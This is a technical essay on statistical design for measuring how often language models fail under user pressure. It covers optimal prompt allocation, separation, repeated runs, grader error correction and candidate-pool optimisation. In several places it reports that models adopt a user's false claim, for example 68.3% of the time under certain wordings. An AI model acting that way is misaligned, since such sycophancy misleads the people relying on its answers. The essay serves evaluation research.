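When γ = 0, the probability is the same everywhere, and the optimal design is the nine-point D-optimal design for equal noise. As γ grows, the points on the edges move away from places where the probability approaches 0 or 1, while the centre point hardly moves. One edge midpoint drops out at γ = 0.3 and another at γ = 1.4, which leaves seven support points.

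Dividing the prompts equally over the grid would give a D-efficiency of 97% at γ = 0, 74% at γ = 1 and 38% at γ = 2. The nonzero values of γ represent large effects, though, since the probability already ranges from about 2% to 99% over the square at γ = 1.

The D-criterion can even exclude a corner. *Optimal Designs for Two-Level Factorial Experiments with Binary Response* (Mandal, Yang and Majumdar, 2010) considers two features at two levels each, with no squares or interaction. It proves that the D-optimal design uses only three of the four corners when 1/(r(1 − r)) at one corner is at least as large as the sum of the other three values. With failure rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 22%, the corner with the 1% rate would get no prompts. The paper doesn't recommend leaving out a corner on the basis of assumed values, and dividing the prompts equally is only slightly less efficient here, with a D-efficiency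 of 85%.

When failure rates vary less, the evaluator can use the designs for equal noise. If r(1 − r) lies between a lowest value u and a highest value U, then for every vector c, cᵀMc for the logistic model lies between u times and U times its equal-noise value. The ordinary E-optimal design therefore has an efficiency of at least u/U for the logistic model. This lower bound is 70% for failure rates between 20% and 35%. It is only 5% for rates between 1% and 30%, although the efficiency in the example was 55% among designs on the three levels.

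Another difficulty is that the smallest eigenvalue only describes small differences from the assumed coefficients. *Optimum design via I-divergence for stable estimation in generalized regression models* (2015) gives an example with binomial outcomes where the true parameter is 0, but the estimate under the locally optimal design is quite likely to be near 1. The paper uses an extended E-criterion that also compares the assumed coefficients with distant ones. In the quadratic logistic model, the likelihood can't have a second peak that misleads the estimate in this way, but it may have no peak at all.

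### When no failures turn up

The allocation that equalises the variances of the three rates gives 37 prompts to the most hesitant users. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance that the model fails on none of these prompts is 0.99³⁷, or 0.69. In that case the observed rate is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity. Lowering the fitted log-odds at −1 always improves the fit slightly, so no finite set of coefficients maximises the likelihood. Software may still return estimates, typically a huge coefficient with a huge standard error.

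This problem, called separation, occurs whenever some quadratic in the features divides the failing prompts from the passing ones, even if both groups have prompts on the boundary. With three levels and three coefficients, the maximum likelihood estimate exists only if every level has at least one failure and one pass.

Even a design that is optimal for the true coefficients can produce data that give no estimate. For a straight line in the log-odds, Karvanen calculated in *Efficient initial designs for binary response data* that this happens with the D-optimal design in 27% of samples with 20 observations and 4% with 40. The problem is more common with a quadratic. Fackle Fornius simulated quadratic logistic curves with one feature. For each of two curves whose probability peaked at 12%, the estimate existed in only 35% of samples with 100 observations placed D-optimally. For the wider of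 these curves, the optimal design puts 33 observations at each of two points where the probability is 2.7%, and the estimate exists only if both groups contain at least one positive outcome.

Spreading the observations over more levels often helps, because the quadratic no longer has to pass through the observed rate at each level. For the wide curve, designs with seven and eight levels gave an estimate in 97% and 98% of samples. For the narrow curve, the same two designs gave an estimate in 0.2% and 21% of samples, which was worse than the D-optimal design, because most of their levels were where positive outcomes almost never occurred.

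Even when an estimate exists, it can still be poor. With the eight-level design and the wide curve, the estimated curvature averaged −0.35, while the true value was −0.1. Fackle Fornius also found that the theoretical variances, which the designs are meant to minimise, were close to the simulated ones only when separation was very rare. *Mastering Rare Event Analysis* (2024), which deals with choosing subsamples from large datasets, warns that a standard variance formula may do poorly when fewer than 15% of outcomes are positive.

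More features make separation more likely. In simulations of small experiments, *Separation in D-optimal experimental designs for the logistic regression model* (2019) found separation more often when the true model had squared and interaction terms. Its frequency could also differ greatly between designs of the same size for the same model. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) shows that, with many features, the chance that an estimate exists drops suddenly from nearly one to nearly zero as the ratio of features to observations grows. This drop comes at a lower ratio when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

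The simplest remedy is to penalise extreme coefficients. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that estimates in logistic regression are always finite if the likelihood is multiplied by Jeffreys' prior, the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. This prior favours coefficients under which the data would be informative. With three levels and three coefficients, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a pass at each level. If none of the 37 prompts at a level fails, the estimated failure rate there is 0.5/38, or 1.3%.

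However, the penalty pulls the estimates towards 50%. If the true rate is 1%, the penalised estimate from 37 prompts averages 2.3%, more than double the true rate. With 487 prompts, it averages 1.1%. A Bayesian prior based on results for earlier models would instead pull the estimate towards a more plausible rate. But no method can extract much information from 37 passes, because a failure rate of nearly 8% would still produce 37 passes in a row 5% of the time.

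An evaluator can also add prompts after separation has occurred. Park (2019) found in *Separation in Optimal Designs for the Logistic Regression Model* that extra observations remove separation most reliably where the predicted probability is 50%, although the resulting designs tend to have lower D-efficiencies. That advice is of limited use when a model's failure rate is well below 50% for every prompt the evaluator can write.

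### Ways round the unknown failure rates

The easiest approach is to guess the rates, perhaps from a previous version of the model, and use the locally optimal design for that guess. The risk is that the guess is as bad as the one above, which left an efficiency of 14%.

A Bayesian design averages the criterion over a range of plausible coefficients. Atkinson and Woods compared a Bayesian D-optimal design with a standard central composite design for a quadratic logistic model with three features and 16 observations. The Bayesian design was better for about 85% of the coefficient values drawn from the prior, and at least 1.75 times as efficient for half of them. Finding a Bayesian design takes a lot of computing, because the software has to recalculate the average each time it changes the design.

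Yang, Mandal and Majumdar (2011), in *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, recommend a shortcut, which is to average the factors r(1 − r) over the prior and then find the D-optimal design for those averages. In an example with three two-level features, this took 2.4 seconds, compared with 122 for the Bayesian design, and the result was 99.98% as efficient. They advise against the shortcut only when the experimenter knows nothing about the coefficients, not even their signs. In that case, they recommend dividing the observations equally.

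The shortcut can fail for E-optimality. Suppose the evaluator thinks that failure rates of 1%, 5% and 30% are as likely as the same rates in reverse order. The averaged factor is then 0.11 at both ends and 0.0475 in the middle, so the shortcut puts 71% of the prompts in the middle. This allocation is only 41% efficient in either order, because prompts at one end always give little information and the averaged factor doesn't reflect this. Maximizing the average smallest eigenvalue instead gives shares of about 32%, 36% and 32%, which are 72% efficient in either order.

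Those shares are also the minimax choice, meaning that no other allocation over the three levels has a better worst-case efficiency. A minimax design requires a range of possible coefficients but no probabilities for them. Atkinson and Woods object that such a design often depends on extreme, very unlikely cases and can be hard to compute. They also explain that the evaluator should compare efficiencies instead of raw criterion values because even the best achievable value depends on the coefficients. Under the logistic model, the raw smallest eigenvalue is lowest when failures are rarest, so a minimax design based on it would mainly suit the case with the fewest failures.

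The last option is to run a pilot, estimate the coefficients and use the estimates to design the rest of the test. Park notes that this is impractical in fields such as military testing, where someone has to approve the whole plan in advance. With language models, a second round is usually easy to run. In theory, the pilot doesn't have to add any prompts to the total. The E-optimal logistic allocation has at least 49 prompts at every level, so an evaluator could start with 49 at each level and still reach the optimal totals.

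A small pilot gives little information about rare failures. With 49 prompts at a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 61%. Estimating that rate to within a factor of two requires about eight failures, which takes about 800 prompts, or most of the budget.

Karvanen proposes a more efficient pilot for curves that rise from near 0 to near 1. It takes a few observations at the midpoint of the range, moves up if they are all negative and down if they are all positive, and repeats this until it finds a level with both outcomes. Making the initial range ten times wider adds only three or four rounds. However, stopping as soon as both outcomes appear biases the estimates. In one set of simulations with a true slope of 1, the estimated slope averaged 2.56 with three observations per round and 1.04 with 100. The method also works poorly for a failure rate that peaks at medium confidence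 or never gets far above zero.

An evaluator who wants the same relative precision at every level can run prompts at each level until eight have failed, which requires no pilot and no prior knowledge of the rates. In the example, this takes about 800, 160 and 27 prompts on average, close to the allocation that equalises the variances of the log-odds. The stopping rule makes the plain fraction of failures about a seventh too high when failures are rare, but dividing 7 by one less than the number of prompts corrects this exactly. The greater drawback is that the number of prompts needed is unpredictable. At the 1% level it has a standard deviation of about 280, so an evaluator who can run only a fixed number of prompts may have to stop before the eighth failure.

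## What if prompts with the same features differ, or the grader makes mistakes?

A support point fixes the features of a conversation but not its content. Many prompts have a moderately confident user pressing a false claim for five turns, and a model may reject one of these claims every time but accept another half the time. In the medical trials by Ping and colleagues, models gave in 16.6% of the time on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, but only 1.8% of the time on questions asking for a general description or the outlook. Every question went through the same 48 conditions, so the users' behaviour can't explain the difference.

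### Repeats or new prompts?

Suppose the failure rate at a support point is 10% on average, but a quarter of the false claims succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do. The variance of the failure rate between prompts, t, is then 0.03. The variance of the outcome within a prompt, averaged over the prompts, is s = 0.06. Together they make 0.09, which is the usual r(1 − r) for a rate of 10%. If the evaluator uses n prompts and runs each of them m times, the estimated failure rate has variance

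(t + s/m)/n

Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. With 100 calls (single runs of the model on a prompt), the variance is 0.0009 for 100 prompts run once each and 0.0036 for ten prompts run ten times each. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points, including for a support point with 400 calls, such as the centre of the E-optimal design for two features.

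| Calls per prompt | Standard error with 100 calls | With 400 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 8.7 |

An evaluator learns less about the failure rate at the centre by running four conversations 100 times each than by running 100 different conversations once each. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If ρ is the correlation between two outcomes of the same prompt, which here is t/(t + s) = 1/3, then m calls to one prompt give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) calls to different prompts. Ten calls to one prompt are equivalent to 2.5 calls to different prompts, and no number of calls to one prompt is equivalent to more than 3.

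With one call per prompt, t and s add up to r(1 − r), so the allocations for pass-or-fail outcomes stay the same however much the prompts differ. A support point given 400 calls therefore needs close to 400 different prompts.

This changes if new prompts are expensive. Let a new prompt cost as much as C calls, and let the whole budget be worth B calls. The evaluator can then afford n = B/(C + m) prompts, and the variance becomes

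(t + s/m)(C + m)/B = (tC + s + tm + sC/m)/B

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on m, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(Cs/t)

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses the same rule for automated research and credits it to William Cochran's 1977 textbook on sampling. In the example, m is √(2C), so if a prompt costs as much as eight calls, the evaluator should run each prompt four times. That costs a third less than reaching the same precision with one run per prompt.

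For coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured an s/t of 0.28, so the best number of runs per problem, m, was 0.53√C, where C is the cost of a problem divided by the cost of a run. Five runs per problem would be right if a problem cost as much as 88 runs. Because m must be a whole number, two runs beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven runs. Getting m somewhat wrong matters little. Compared with the best m, using five runs would widen the interval by 1.3% if a problem cost ten times as much as those 88 runs, and by 9% if it cost a tenth as much.

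Language models can easily write false claims, but someone may have to check them. Ping and colleagues had a model write one for each of 500 medical questions and a physician verify it. One of the supposedly false claims was that red meat is a dietary source of iron, which is true. If an expert has to check every prompt, it makes sense to run each one a few times. Even otherwise, it's worth running some prompts at least twice, because the data can't separate t from s with only one call per prompt.

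### What many repeats are good for

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran the 5,694 prompts of the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% in both runs, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290.

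Both results are to be expected. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in five calls and a 95% chance in 150, but it contributes the same 2% to the average in either case. An evaluator therefore needs many repeats to list the prompts that can fail, but not to estimate a failure-rate surface. Both runs used the same prompts, so the agreement between the two rates doesn't measure the error from the choice of prompts. If AIRBench's prompts were a random sample of a larger population, that error could be as large as 0.35 percentage points for Qwen, and more repeats wouldn't reduce it.

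*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when estimates are precise enough. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it cut the number of calls by 57% to 97% and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison, too, is with a full run on the same items.

The prompts' text explained some of the differences between them. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-call results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained a quarter of the Qwen failures that appeared later. A property that predicts failures this well may be worth adding as a prompt feature, and the surface would then account for part of t.

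### Random intercepts for claims and wordings

When a prompt appears more than once in the data, the analysis has to allow for it. If the evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each and treats the 1,000 outcomes as independent, the standard error in the example comes out at 0.95 percentage points when it should be 1.9. The usual remedy is a random intercept, which lets each prompt i shift the log-odds by its own amount uᵢ:

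log(r/(1 − r)) = f(x)ᵀβ + uᵢ

The regression treats the shifts as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates their standard deviation along with β. Ping and colleagues fitted such a regression with one intercept for each medical question and another for each language model. The standard deviation was 2.90 for questions and 1.45 for language models, so the outcome varied more between questions than between models.

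With a standard deviation of 2.90, a question one standard deviation more susceptible than the typical one has 18 times the odds of failure. If the typical question had a failure rate of 0.5%, the rate would be 8% for a question one standard deviation more susceptible and 62% at two standard deviations. The average over all questions would be about 6%, twelve times the typical question's rate. The curve f(x)ᵀβ describes the typical prompt, so an evaluator who wants the average failure rate at each support point has to average over the distribution of intercepts. Single coefficients also describe effects for a given prompt, not effects on the average rate. *Talked Out of the Truth* states that its odds ratios are comparisons within an item and tend to be larger than the effects on overall rates.

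The statistical model needs a separate intercept for each wording of a prompt. Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position* that benchmarks usually phrase each question in only one way. *Talked Out of the Truth* instead tested four wordings for each of its five types of pressure, on the same items, and fitted a model that allowed for differences between wordings of the same type. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 2.26 between items, 0.94 between types of pressure and 0.45 between wordings of one type. Models adopted the wrong answer 47.3% of the time when the user said "It's" followed by that answer, and 68.3% of the time when the user introduced it with "The correct answer is".

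The study's first wordings for belief and conviction would have misled anyone interested in how the user's confidence affects models. With those wordings, models gave in 32.5% of the time to a user who believed the wrong answer and 26.1% of the time to one who was absolutely convinced of it. In each of the three paraphrases, models gave in more often to the convinced user, by 6 to 11 percentage points. Even with all four wordings, there was not enough data to tell whether belief or conviction makes models give in more often.

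An evaluator who writes one template per support point would have this problem at every point. The failure rates of different wordings of the same type had a standard deviation of between 6 and 7 percentage points, averaged over the five types. A support point with a single template therefore has an error of about that size, however many claims the evaluator puts into the template, while the sampling error of 400 calls is at most 2.5 points. With seven or eight templates per support point, the two errors would be about equal.

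### The same claims at every support point

The evaluator can also reuse each claim at every support point. With the E-optimal shares for two features, each of 50 claims gets 20 calls, one at each corner, two at each edge midpoint and eight in the centre. Suppose a persuasive claim raises the failure rate by the same amount at every support point, with t and s as before. The table compares this plan with 1,000 separate claims, in percentage points.

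| Standard error of | 1,000 claims, one call each | 50 claims, 20 calls each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Each slope | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Interaction | 2.1 | 1.7 |

When the evaluator reuses the same claims at each support point, differences between claims cancel out in comparisons between the points. This improves the estimates of every coefficient except the constant, so it suits an evaluator who treats the constant as a nuisance parameter. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* similarly compares models on the same prompts, because models tend to fail on the same ones. The differences cancel only partly if some claims work only in certain kinds of conversation.

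### When the grader is wrong

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with more items, wordings and runs from the effects of fixed choices, such as the scoring method, that don't shrink. If a language model grades the responses, its mistakes won't shrink with more items, wordings or runs either.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of real passes that it lets through. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the grader flags a share q of the responses, where

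q = 0.90r + 0.02(1 − r) = 0.02 + 0.88r

An outcome graded without error carries information 1/(r(1 − r)) about the failure rate r. An outcome from this grader carries 0.88²/(q(1 − q)). The last column of the table gives the second quantity as a share of the first. This share is the same for information about the log-odds.

| True failure rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are real failures | Information kept |
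|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% | 27% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% | 61% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 95% | 80% |

False alarms matter most where real failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, more than two thirds of the flagged responses are fine, and 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as 274 would with a perfect grader.

This shifts the allocation towards prompts that rarely fail. The next table gives the shares, in percent, for the earlier example of three levels of confidence with failure rates of 1%, 5% and 30%, assuming the evaluator knows the grader's error rates.

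| Allocation | Shares with a perfect grader | Shares with this grader | Prompts needed to match 1,000 with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance for the three rates | 4, 18, 79 | 10, 21, 70 | 1,410 |
| D-optimal | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 1,950 |
| E-optimal, logistic | 49, 46, 5 | 63, 34, 3 | 2,530 |
| Equal variance for the three log-odds | 80, 17, 4 | 90, 8, 1 | 3,220 |

Ignoring the errors also biases the surface. If the quadratic describes the failure rate itself, every coefficient except the constant shrinks by 12%. If it describes the log-odds instead, the bias is harder to predict. In the example, the slope falls from 1.87 to 1.30, while the curvature rises from 0.22 to 0.46. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) also describes the bias in logistic regression as severe.

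### Correcting the grader with human labels

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for q to get the Rogan–Gladen estimator,

r = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (q − 0.02)/0.88. For a regression, the evaluator can instead put 0.02 + 0.88r into the likelihood as the probability of a flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a subset of responses that people have labelled.

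The uncertainty in those estimates can easily exceed all the other uncertainty in the corrected rate. With 1,000 prompts and a true failure rate of 1%, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points if the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. The standard error rises to 1.3 points if the evaluator has estimated them from 200 real passes and 100 real failures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on a different grading task, close to the values assumed here. But the specificity was based on three errors in 94 cases, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate between about 1% and 9%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between a confident and a neutral condition in this way and got an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points.

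When failures are rare, a cheaper method is to have a person check every flagged response. At a 1% failure rate, the grader flags about 29 of 1,000 responses, and nine of them are real failures. If the person makes no mistakes, those 29 checks remove all the false alarms and raise the information from 27% to 90% of its error-free value. The grader still misses one failure in ten, so the estimated failure rate is 10% too low unless the evaluator corrects for that, but this hardly matters for telling one failure in 100 from one in 1,000. Simulations in *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) support checking flagged responses first. With 10,000 records and money to validate 400, the best designs favoured records with the rarer recorded outcome.

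The labelled responses also have to resemble the ones in the test. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their grader with a person on 200 responses. The grader flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the person passed, a false-alarm rate of 16%. That rate can't hold for the full benchmark, where the grader flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's responses. With the sample's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a failure rate of about −15%. The sample probably contained many more borderline cases than the full benchmark, since nearly half of its responses were failures.

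Labels collected for one model may not suit another either. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an evaluator can reuse them across models only if the grader errs equally often on each. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, one of three graders put GPT-5.4-Mini's rate of sycophantic reasoning at 70%, while the other two averaged 43%. The same grader put Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate at 31%, while the others averaged 46%. Correcting both figures to match the other graders would therefore require different error rates for the two models.

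Grader errors distort a failure-rate surface most when they vary with the features. If the false-alarm rate rises from 2% in short conversations to 6% in long ones, a model that never fails will seem to get worse as conversations get longer. The evaluator therefore needs human labels from all parts of the design region.

### Errors in the features

An evaluator can easily count the number of turns, but has to judge how confident a user is. How much errors in that judgement matter depends on whether the evaluator writes prompts to match a target level of confidence or selects prompts by their confidence rating.

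Suppose the evaluator writes prompts to a target confidence x, and the actual confidence scatters around the target with the same variance v at every target. Statisticians call this scatter Berkson error. The average of the squared confidence is then x² + v. If the failure rate is quadratic, the scatter adds θ₁₁v to the constant and leaves the slope, curvature and interaction unbiased.

Selecting prompts from logs by a noisy rating is worse. Some prompts get the highest ratings because the rater overestimated them, so the top-rated prompts are on average less extreme than their ratings suggest. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in confidence. If confidence and rating errors are both normally distributed, the estimated slope shrinks in proportion to the reliability, and the curvature in proportion to its square. With a reliability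 of 0.8, the evaluator would find 80% of the slope and 64% of the curvature. Dividing the estimates by these factors removes the bias, but makes the variance of the slope 1.6 times, and that of the curvature 2.4 times, as large as the standard formulas give.

Averaging several ratings is a better remedy. Basta and colleagues used four raters. If each rater has a reliability of 0.8 and the raters' errors are independent, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.94, and the estimated curvature is 89% of its true size. The evaluator pays for these ratings only once, because the same prompts can be used to test later models.

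## How is a design found when the prompt features fill neither a cube nor a ball?

The designs for the cube and the ball assume that the evaluator can combine features freely up to a simple limit, but real prompts often don't allow this. Some combinations are impossible, such as five cited sources in a ten-word message. Some features are shares that must add up to one, such as the fractions of a user's turns spent repeating the claim, citing evidence and appealing to emotion. An evaluator who has to use existing prompts can choose only from the combinations in the pool.

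Many features are also discrete, which usually reduces efficiency only slightly. If conversations can last from one to eight turns, none has the middle length of 4.5. The E-optimal design for a quadratic in length then puts about 200 of 1,000 prompts at each end and 300 each at four and five turns, and it is 95% as efficient as the design that uses the exact middle. But if a feature has only two levels, such as whether the user cites a source, the evaluator has to leave its square out of the model, because the square is always 1 when the levels are coded as −1 and +1.

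In most of these cases, the evaluator can list the available feature combinations and choose among them. Somogyi, Rosa and Harman (2024) note in *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Optimal Design of Multi-Response Experiments* that a fine grid can often replace a continuous region without much loss of efficiency.

### The semidefinite programme

Suppose the list has n candidates, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎. The evaluator looks for shares w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and for the largest number t such that the matrix

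w₁ f(x₍₁₎)f(x₍₁₎)ᵀ + … + wₙ f(x₍ₙ₎)f(x₍ₙ₎)ᵀ − tI

is nonnegative definite, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting tI lowers every eigenvalue of the information matrix by t. The condition therefore holds exactly when the smallest eigenvalue is at least t, and the largest possible t is the best λ that any design on the list can have.

A problem of this kind, with a linear objective and a matrix that must stay nonnegative definite, is a semidefinite programme. Standard software finds its global optimum, even when eigenvalues tie for the smallest. *A Class of Semidefinite Programs with rank-one solutions* (2009) credits this formulation of E-optimality to a 1998 paper by Vandenberghe, Boyd and Wu.

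Most solvers also return the solution of a second problem, called the dual. Here that solution is the matrix Z used as the certificate in the E-optimality theorem, so the evaluator gets both the design and a proof that it is optimal.

The programme is easy to adapt. For a logistic model, the evaluator multiplies each term by r(1 − r). If the pool contains only 50 prompts of some kind, an upper limit of 50/1,000 on their share keeps the design from allocating more than 50. If the evaluator has already run some prompts, they add the information from those prompts as a constant matrix. *Discrete eigenvalue optimization from entropic smoothing and first-order methods* (2026) calls this last version Bayesian E-optimal design, because the constant matrix can also represent prior knowledge about the coefficients.

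### A pool without very confident users

For example, the prompts in an existing pool might vary in one feature, the user's confidence, with scores of 0, 5 and 7.5 out of 10. The coded levels are −1, 0 and 0.5. With three levels and three coefficients, the programme is small enough to solve by hand.

As on the full range, the error that is hardest to detect has the same size at all three levels and alternates in sign. The quadratic 4x² + 2x − 1 equals 1, −1 and 1 there, and the squares of its coefficients add up to 21. The function

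(4x² + 2x − 1)²/21

therefore equals 1/21 at every level in the pool, so no design on the pool can have a smallest eigenvalue above 1/21. Shares of 2/21, 11/21 and 8/21 reach this value.

On the full range, λ was 1/5. Without very confident users, the evaluator would need 4,200 prompts to estimate the worst-estimated combination as precisely as 1,000 prompts would on the full range. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 prompts and σ = 0.4.

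| Available levels | Prompts at each level used | λ | Constant | Slope | Curvature | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from −1 to +1 | 200 at −1, 600 at 0, 200 at +1 | 0.200 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| −1, 0 and 0.5 | 95 at −1, 524 at 0, 381 at 0.5 | 0.048 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| −1, −0.25, 0 and 0.5 | 174 at −1, 524 at −0.25, 302 at 0.5 | 0.061 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

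The smaller range hardly changes the standard error of the constant but doubles that of the curvature. A shortage of prompts at one level matters much less. If the pool has only 50 prompts at −1 instead of the 95 the design requires, putting 550 at 0 and 400 at 0.5 lowers λ by only 6%.

### Which new prompts would help?

The certificate also shows where new prompts would be useful. *Removal of the points that do not support an E-optimal experimental design* (Harman and Rosa, 2018) states the E-optimality theorem for a finite list of candidates, where the certificate must be at most λ only at those candidates. An evaluator can therefore calculate it at feature combinations missing from the pool and check whether it exceeds λ.

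In the example, the certificate exceeds its bound everywhere between −0.5 and 0. Its highest value in this gap is at −0.25, where 4x² + 2x − 1 equals −1.25 and the certificate is 56% above the bound. Writing prompts with a confidence of −0.25, or 3.75 out of 10, would therefore allow a better design. Adding this level to the list and solving the programme again gives the last row of the table. The new design moves all the prompts at 0 to −0.25, and λ rises by 28%. Its certificate stays within the bound everywhere from −1 to 0.5, so no other level in that range would improve it.

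From the first certificate's maximum, the evaluator could have known in advance that the gain would be at most 56%.

The certificate is much higher beyond 0.5, reaching 25 times the bound at +1. Adding prompts there, with completely certain users, would bring λ back to 1/5. If the evaluator can write such prompts at a reasonable cost, they would be far more useful than prompts at −0.25.

This diagnostic needs more care when the smallest eigenvalue is tied, because there may be several certificates, and a new combination can violate one while satisfying another. The safe check is to add the combination to the list and solve the programme again.

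### Long lists

Repeating these steps gives a general method for continuous regions. The evaluator solves the problem on a short list of points, finds the point in the region that violates the certificate most, adds it to the list and solves again. *Adaptive discretization algorithms for locally optimal experimental design* (Schmid, Seufert and Bortz, 2024) proves convergence rates for methods of this kind under smooth criteria such as A- and D-optimality, but the rates don't cover E-optimality.

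A long list of candidates can exhaust a computer's memory. Harman and Rosa could solve problems with up to about 10,000 candidates on a machine with 4 GB. They therefore derived a test that uses any reasonably good design to identify candidates that no E-optimal design can include. In their example, two features form a grid of 25,921 points on the square, and a randomly chosen constraint, x₂ ≤ 0.61 − 4.51x₁, leaves 14,701 of them as candidates. They first solved the problem on a coarser grid of 3,717 points, which took less than three seconds. They used that design to delete 12,895 candidates in about three and a half minutes, then solved the problem for the rest in less than two seconds. The final design is optimal for all 14,701 candidates.

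That model had no interaction term. With one, the test deleted only 5,108 candidates, and solving the problem for the remaining 9,593 took about 40 minutes.

The support points in the example without an interaction lie on three lines, where x₁ is −1, −0.325 and 0.35. The constraint keeps x₁ from going above 0.35 on this grid, and −0.325 is the midpoint of the remaining range. The one-feature certificate for that range shows that λ can't exceed 0.036, compared with 0.2 on the full square. The narrower range of x₁ is therefore the main reason λ is lower, and an evaluator who could relax the constraint should first try to widen that range.

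Some lists of candidates are too long to write down, since twenty features at three levels each already give 3.5 billion combinations. *Computing Experiment-Constrained D-Optimal Designs* (Pillai, Ponte and colleagues, 2024) describes the allowed combinations by their levels and linear constraints, and uses integer programming to generate promising candidates as needed. The paper considers only D-optimality, but its search maximises an expression of the form f(x)ᵀGf(x), so in principle it could also look for violations of an E-optimality certificate.

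Another way to avoid large semidefinite programmes is to replace the smallest eigenvalue with a smooth approximation. *Discrete eigenvalue optimization from entropic smoothing and first-order methods* does this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each step moves some of the budget to the most promising candidate and bounds the remaining error. Somogyi and colleagues instead use a family of criteria indexed by a number, where 0 gives D-optimality, 1 gives A-optimality and larger numbers come closer to E-optimality. With six coefficients, the optimal design for index 50 has an E-efficiency of at least 96%.

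### Moving the prompts instead of listing them

*Gradient flow for finding E-optimal designs* (Shi, Toh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a fixed number of equally weighted points, called particles, at random places in the region. It then moves them in small steps that increase λ, so it doesn't need a list of candidate points.

If a single direction c has the smallest eigenvalue, each particle moves uphill on (cᵀf(x))². In the pool example, particles at 0 would move left, towards −0.25. A particle that would leave the region goes to the nearest point inside it. When several directions tie, a move that increases the information in one may reduce it in another, so the method solves a small semidefinite programme to find the move that raises λ fastest. Its matrix has one row for each tied direction, which means 3 rows at the optimum for two features on the cube and 15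 for five.

The method requires a convex region, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This rules out a fixed pool of prompts or a region with a hole. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version where the particles move continuously, every design they approach in the limit is stationary, meaning that no small movement of the particles increases λ to first order.

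A stationary design need not be optimal. Suppose there is one feature, with a third of the particles at each of −1, 0 and +1. The particles at the ends could increase λ only by leaving the region, and the gradient of λ is zero for those in the middle, so none of them moves. Yet the E-efficiency of this design is only 73%. Improving it requires moving some particles all the way from the ends to the middle, which won't happen in small steps.

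Shi and colleagues compared their method with particle swarm optimisation, a general-purpose search in which many candidate designs move towards the best ones found so far. Both methods used designs with 100 equally weighted points. The table gives the smallest eigenvalue from their method and from 100 runs of the swarm.

| Model and region | Particle method | Swarm, best run | Swarm, mean | Swarm, worst run | Optimum |
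|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, two features, cube | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Quadratic, two features, ball | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Quadratic, five features, cube | 0.192 | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.062 | 0.200 |
| Quadratic, five features, ball | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Logistic, seven features from −3 to +3 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.150 | unknown |

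The methods differed most clearly for five features on the cube, where the particle method reached 96% efficiency and the best swarm run reached 84%. This comparison somewhat favors the particle method, because the swarm was a basic version and was still improving on the five-feature problems when it reached its limit of 1,000 steps. The particle method's 4% shortfall may be partly due to the restriction to 100 equal weights.

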